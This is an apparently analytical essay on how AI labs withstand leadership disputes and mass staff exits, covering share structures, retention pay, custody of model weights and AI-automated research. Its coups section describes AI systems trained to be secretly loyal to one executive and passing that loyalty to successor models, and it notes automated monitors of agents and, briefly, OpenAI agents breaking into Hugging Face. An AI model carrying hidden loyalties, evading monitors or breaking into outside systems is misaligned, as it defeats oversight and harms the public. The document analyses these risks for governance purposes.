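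Anthropic's trust is stronger than that board in one respect, since the directors it elects can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors had that power too, but the staff defeated them. Criticism that the trust is powerless focused on shareholders, who turned out to be easier to keep out of the decision than staff. The trustees would have to persuade researchers, because no class of stock gives them power over people who can resign.

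### Do votes turn staff influence into a formal power?

Anthropic's employees get a vote with legal effect, which OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023. The Class E shares cover only limited matters, and Business Standard reports that they would break ties on some corporate issues. Dismissing a chief executive remains the board's decision, and employees have no tie-breaking vote on it.

A vote on the trust's powers could change how staff behave in a dispute. An employee who objected to a dismissal would no longer have to threaten to leave to be heard. Staying might even become the better way to fight the dismissal, because Class E shares are for employees and anyone who resigned would presumably lose the vote. If a few hundred of the angriest of the 5,300 employees resigned early, the loss of their votes could decide a close result in favour of the board.

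A secret ballot also measures opinion more accurately than a public letter. Employees don't have to go along with their colleagues, and a worker who depends on the company for a visa can vote either way. The disadvantage for the staff is that a vote doesn't show what they would give up to get the result they want. An employee may vote to reinstate a founder without intending to resign if the vote fails.

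Losing such a vote could leave a board worse off than having no vote. Like the OpenAI letter, an official count showing 90% of staff opposed to the new management would give each employee reason to think that others might leave too, and a sponsor could make its offer the same afternoon.

The Class E shares are a poor basis for lasting employee power, because they disappear when the founders' share does. If most of the founders left, the staff would lose their votes at the end of the transition, just as the trust became the main power in the company. The shares are more likely meant to give the founders' side a broader base than seven people in a dispute with the trust, and to stop the founders from acting against the trust when their own staff disagree. If the shares were meant to represent employees for their own sake, they would not depend on how many founders remained.

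The employees' vote is therefore formal, but it depends on the founders. Even before they had that vote, employees could leave for another lab that wanted them, and they can still do so over any decision, including those they can't vote on.

### Labs with a controlling owner

At xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, one person or company can impose a decision. Musk runs SpaceX and still controls most of its votes after its June 2026 listing. He could replace xAI's managers the same day if they defied him, and could replace SpaceX's directors if they tried to dismiss him.

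Zuckerberg has similar protection at Meta, where shares with ten votes each gave him about three-fifths of all votes in 2025. Legal 500 reports that in 2026 a shareholder sued in Delaware's Court of Chancery over a change to Meta's share structure designed to preserve Zuckerberg's control. The founders of the internet company Cloudflare are in litigation in the same court, having tried to strengthen their control seven years after the company went public. Anthropic avoided this kind of lawsuit by creating the founders' share before the public bought any stock, so investors knew about it when they bought.

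Alphabet's managers can dismiss Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and they answer to Alphabet's founders, Page and Brin, who hold just over half of the company's votes. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's leaders negotiated for years over a legal structure that would have given it more independence. Google ended the talks without agreeing, The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021.

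DeepMind did not break apart over that refusal. Google supplied its compute and covered its losses, and few other companies could then have done the same for a team that size. As the bargaining example in an earlier section predicts, an owner gets more of what it wants when staff have no other sponsor to go to. The same refusal would be riskier for Google in 2026, because half a dozen companies could equip a departing team.

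A controlling owner prevents fights over who is in charge, but staff can still leave over decisions they dislike. In 2025 Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang, a newly recruited entrepreneur, in charge of Meta's AI work. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, had set up its fundamental research lab in 2013 and disagreed with the industry's bet on large language models. He left at the end of 2025 to found his own company. Neither Wang's appointment nor LeCun's departure required a vote by directors or shareholders. Musk's undisputed control of xAI did not stop its co-founders from leaving either, and he seems to have used it to push some of them out.

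These labs survive such losses because the owner's money and data centres remain. The drawback is that nobody inside the company can remove the owner. According to The Straits Times, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had tried for years to raise them at annual meetings. Those shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg. Similarly, if a board believed a controlling owner was about to release a dangerous model, its members could do little more than object in public or resign, as any researcher can.

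## Ways to make a lab harder to break, and what they cost

A lab can make a mass exit less likely, but every method has drawbacks, and some methods also protect leaders whom staff are right to oppose. Whether the drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how much harm the lab's breakup would do.

### Is fracture bad?

People who want labs to stay intact worry most about labs racing each other. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that each company can slow its own work but not the others', so they all move faster than any of them thinks wise. The paper is about competition in general, but when a team leaves to found a lab, one more company must agree to any slowdown.

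OpenAI's founders saw this danger early. In their charter, they promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to start helping it. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* quotes the clause and expresses doubt that a company with investors could have kept the promise. Anthropic describes itself in similar terms, but OpenAI competes with it.

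A split can also do damage inside the lab. Staff may not know for days who has authority over the model weights, and the people who guard the weights may be among those leaving. Directors who remember November 2023 may also keep a chief executive they consider dangerous, because dismissing him could destroy the company.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the most general argument on the other side, which is that leaders who depend on other people's work must keep enough of those people willing to do it. Researchers who can leave a lab can refuse to help with something reckless. Anthropic's founders and Jan Leike both left OpenAI partly over safety. According to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Jacob Coxon's accusations when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 drove a surge of public anxiety about AI.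 Within days, Amodei and Altman were calling for slower development. Coxon may not have changed their minds, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

Anthropic's history supports both sides. Because Amodei left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, the slowdown he proposed needs the consent of more labs than it otherwise would. But if he had stayed, perhaps no head of a leading lab would have proposed one.

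Most of the harm comes from hundreds of people leaving in the same week, whereas Anthropic lost one researcher through Coxon's protest. A good remedy would keep individuals free to resign, since most of the benefit comes from that freedom, but give the staff as a whole time to learn the facts before they act.

### Successors and published reasons

A board could secure a successor's public commitment before dismissing a chief executive and publish its reasons when it announces the dismissal, which OpenAI's board did not do in 2023.

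Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written record that begins before any important decision. It would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided and whether anyone could still reverse the decision. An outside supervisor would read all of it, while the public would see a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object safely. They designed the record for decisions about training and releasing models, but it would also suit the dismissal of a chief executive. Employees deciding whether to sign a protest letter would know that someone had argued in the chief executive's defence.

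Preparing to replace an executive makes a leak more likely, and a named successor can become a rival long before the board needs one. A detailed record could also help a dismissed executive sue, and it would serve no real purpose if the board wrote down objections only after making up its mind. OpenAI has prepared successors for lower posts, such as its head of compute, but it did not publish WilmerHale's summary until months after the 2023 crisis.

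INSEAD Knowledge puts much of the blame on OpenAI's founders, who were increasingly divided while they sat on the board with outside directors. It recommends a separate founders' board, and directors who make divided founders either reunite or withdraw. Anthropic's founders have something similar in the company that holds their special share, where they can settle disputes before they reach the directors. The drawback is that directors would find it even harder to overrule founders who are united.

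### Compute and pay that outlast a chief executive

A lab can write its compute contracts so that a change of chief executive or board does not let the supplier leave. Anthropic's leases with Broadcom, which bind both sides unless one defaults, come close to this. The supplier could also promise not to hire or equip a departing team for, say, six months. In the earlier bargaining example, a team without a sponsor got 45 instead of 70, so this promise might help a board more than any change to the voting rules.

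Suppliers would charge for promising to give up these options, and competition law might not allow such a promise. In 2010 the US Department of Justice sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements not to approach one another's staff, and the companies settled by abandoning the agreements. A promise that lasted only a short time and was tied to a large compute contract would be easier to defend legally.

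Buying compute from several suppliers, as Anthropic does, protects a lab if one of them sides against it. But the lab has to commit to extra minimum payments, and a departing team can get compute from any one supplier that hasn't agreed to turn it away.

A lab can also make share sales depend less on one leader than OpenAI's 2023 tender offer did. It could set sale dates in advance and have buyers commit to them whoever is in charge, though buyers would pay less on those terms. Anthropic's listing had a similar effect. Once the lock-up ends, its staff can sell on Nasdaq without needing a buyer who backs a particular chief executive, but they may get a poor price after one is dismissed.

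A retention payment would work faster. Suppose everyone still employed six months after a change of chief executive gets $1 million in cash. In the threshold model, staying then pays 2 + 4(1 − *x*) million dollars. A person with an outside offer of $3 million would leave only if they expected more than 75% of their colleagues to go, compared with 50% without the payment. For Anthropic's 5,300 employees, this would cost $5.3 billion, or about 4% of its September cash. Staff would have more reason to trust this promise than Dewey's partners had to trust theirs. But some would leave once they were paid, and the old leader's supporters might see the payment as a bribe.

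### Votes and the right to object

Anthropic's Class E shares give employees a vote on a few matters, but not on who runs the company. German law lets workers at companies with more than 2,000 employees in Germany elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the top managers. The chair, who usually represents shareholders, can break a tie.

A lab whose employees elected some of its directors would find out what staff thought of a dismissal before it happened, but it would also struggle to remove a popular leader. If OpenAI's employees had elected half the directors in 2023, Altman would probably have kept his job without a crisis, whether or not he deserved to.

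Rosenbacke and colleagues favour protecting individuals who object. Their example is Toyota's andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to stop the factory without being punished. A researcher who could pause a dangerous training run would have less need to resign. But false alarms would be expensive. At the rate Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, idling a tenth of that capacity for one day would waste about $11 million.

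It is also hard for a lab to guarantee that nobody will suffer for objecting. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, for example, their colleagues had no published evidence to check the company's reasons against.

### Who holds the weights during a dispute

OpenAI's chief executive changed three times between Friday and Wednesday during the 2023 crisis. If two of the people involved had given conflicting orders about the model weights, an engineer would have had to guess whom to obey. A custody rule would set in advance who can copy, delete or release the weights, and who can start a new training run from them. The lab could keep serving customers during a dispute.

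One technical method is to encrypt the weights and split the key, so that unlocking a copy requires any three of five holders to agree. Another is to limit how fast data can leave the lab's servers. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, someone could copy it out in about 27 minutes. At 10 megabits per second it would take more than 18 days, so security staff would have a good chance of noticing. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025 and began to require a second person's approval for access to weights.

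Both methods slow down ordinary research. A split key can also lock the board out of its own model if three of the five holders resign with the founder. Some holders should be outsiders, such as an auditor or a law firm, and they would have to be available at any hour.

Weights can also be stored in suppliers' data centres, because labs sell their models through cloud companies. The contracts should specify whose instructions a supplier must follow in a dispute. Requiring a certified board resolution would be safer than accepting an email from whoever claims to be chief executive. Custody of the weights matters less if a partner already has a licence to the model, as Microsoft did in 2023.

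A lab must now keep track of its AI agents as well. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an agent can keep carrying out an instruction long after the person who gave it has moved on. If 300 researchers resigned, the remaining staff would have to find the agents they had left running that day, stop some and take over the rest.

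### Rules that do not rely on the board

Most of these remedies work only if the board is competent and honest. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an outside check in which government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI companies. Joining would be voluntary. A certified company would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return, people harmed by a customer's misuse of its models could not sue the company for that harm.

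Ball proposes regulating companies instead of individual models, because models change too often. This would help in a leadership dispute, since the obligations would stay with the company whoever ran it. A team that left to found another lab would start without the legal protection and need its own certificate.

But a reckless new chief executive could take the company out of a voluntary scheme. People harmed by misuse would lose a possible source of compensation. Certifiers that compete for clients also have a reason to be lenient, although Ball's plan includes safeguards against this.

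Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor with the authority to stop a lab, first under a contract and later under law. Directors who feared a release could then go to the supervisor without dismissing anyone. INSEAD Knowledge argues that no group of six people can decide how fast AI should develop for everyone's benefit, and would leave that decision to the industry or governments. But governments can have other aims, as Anthropic found when it refused the Pentagon's terms.

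Anthropic has tried a much weaker version. In 2026 it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff. METR could publish its main conclusions but had no power to stop anything. According to a notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster.

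### What if AI does the research?

A lab that needed fewer researchers would be harmed less by losing them. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow AI's part in building its own successors. Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) explains that Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from start to finish while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

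These are Anthropic's own figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each kind of task was. If Claude consistently overrates itself, the 26% figure is too high, but a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise.

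In a more independent estimate, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). METR thought the true speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if the calculation includes other labs' models.

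If AI supplies four-fifths of a doubling in pace, the lab becomes about 1.8 times as fast. On the very crude assumption that progress is proportional to the number of researchers, the lab could then lose 44% of them and still match its pace of a year earlier. But its rivals would probably have sped up too, and the damage would be much greater if the researchers who left were the ones who decide what to try next.

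People still make most of those decisions. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR on work relevant to AI research. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said METR's assessment of the company found that AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

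Agents also need people to direct them. At Anthropic, agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* If half the supervisors left, starting more agents would mostly increase the number waiting for input.

A lab may therefore come to depend on fewer people before it stops depending on staff at all. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Twenty of those people could agree privately to leave, without a public letter, and the company would lose a fifth of its human judgement. Replacements might also be scarce. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*, so fewer people are learning to do the senior jobs.

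At the same time, automation lets a lab's owners withhold something new from researchers who resign: access to its unreleased models. The models behind Anthropic's recent acceleration were unreleased, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Losing access would matter little to a researcher joining a lab with equally good models, but a new company might be months behind.

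This could change quickly. METR saw signs that fully autonomous AI contributions would soon play a larger part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July. If AI could choose research directions as well as carry them out, the owners in the bargaining example could rebuild almost everything without the team, and threatening to resign would give the team very little bargaining power.

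### AI-enabled coups

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think losing this check would be dangerous far beyond the lab. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could replace these people and obeyed only one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

They describe how this could start at a lab. A chief executive who had replaced most of the researchers could order AI systems to make their successors secretly loyal to him. Those successors could pass the loyalty on to later models, including some that the armed forces might use. Few people would be close enough to the work to notice. He could also keep the most capable models to himself and use them for hacking, weapons design or political strategy.

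People at Anthropic can now check only a small fraction of its agents' work themselves. According to company figures reported by Mint, the agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a human. Whoever controls the monitors has a great deal of influence over what other employees find out, although nothing suggests that these agents are secretly loyal to anyone.

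Davidson and his co-authors' argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and cyber-attack. Claude cannot yet run Anthropic's research alone, but they are writing about future systems and want safeguards in place before those exist.

Staff are also an unreliable check on an ambitious leader, who could be as popular as Altman was in 2023. But employees who would sign a letter for a popular boss might still refuse to help him seize a country, so staff may be a better check on a coup than on ordinary recklessness.

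Developers could replace part of the human check by training models to refuse to help anyone take power illegally. Someone who controls the training could remove that refusal, so outsiders would need to audit the models for hidden loyalties. Another risk is that a government that took the warning seriously might put its own allies in charge of the labs, which would concentrate power in their hands instead.

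### Remedies that work against each other

| Remedy | When a board dismisses a dangerous leader | When a dangerous leader controls the board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppliers promise not to back a departing team | The leader's supporters have fewer places to go | Staff who object have fewer places to go |
| Retention pay | The successor has time to win people over | Staff have a reason to keep working for the leader |
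| Staff votes | Staff may restore the leader | Staff may block the leader, if they see the danger |
| Split keys to the weights | The leader can't take or delete the model alone | Independent holders may prevent misuse |
| Automated research | The lab can manage without the leader's supporters | The leader can manage without objectors |
| Outside supervisor | Staff can get a neutral view of the board's reasons | The supervisor can order a stop that the board will not |

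Supplier promises, retention pay and automated research all help whoever legally controls the lab. Suppose a chief executive whose allies hold four of the board's seven seats ignores warnings about a new model. The other three directors can't outvote those allies. Researchers who resign in protest have no sponsor for six months, and each gives up $1 million if retention pay is in force. Rules that might have saved OpenAI's board in 2023 would protect this chief executive from the other directors and the staff.

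A lab could reduce this conflict by making the protection conditional and temporary. Retention pay and supplier promises might take effect only after a change of chief executive, once an outside supervisor had confirmed that the board had recorded its evidence and heard the other side. They would expire after six months. The supervisor would not need to agree with the dismissal, but it would have to decide within about a day, because OpenAI's board gave in to pressure in less than a week.
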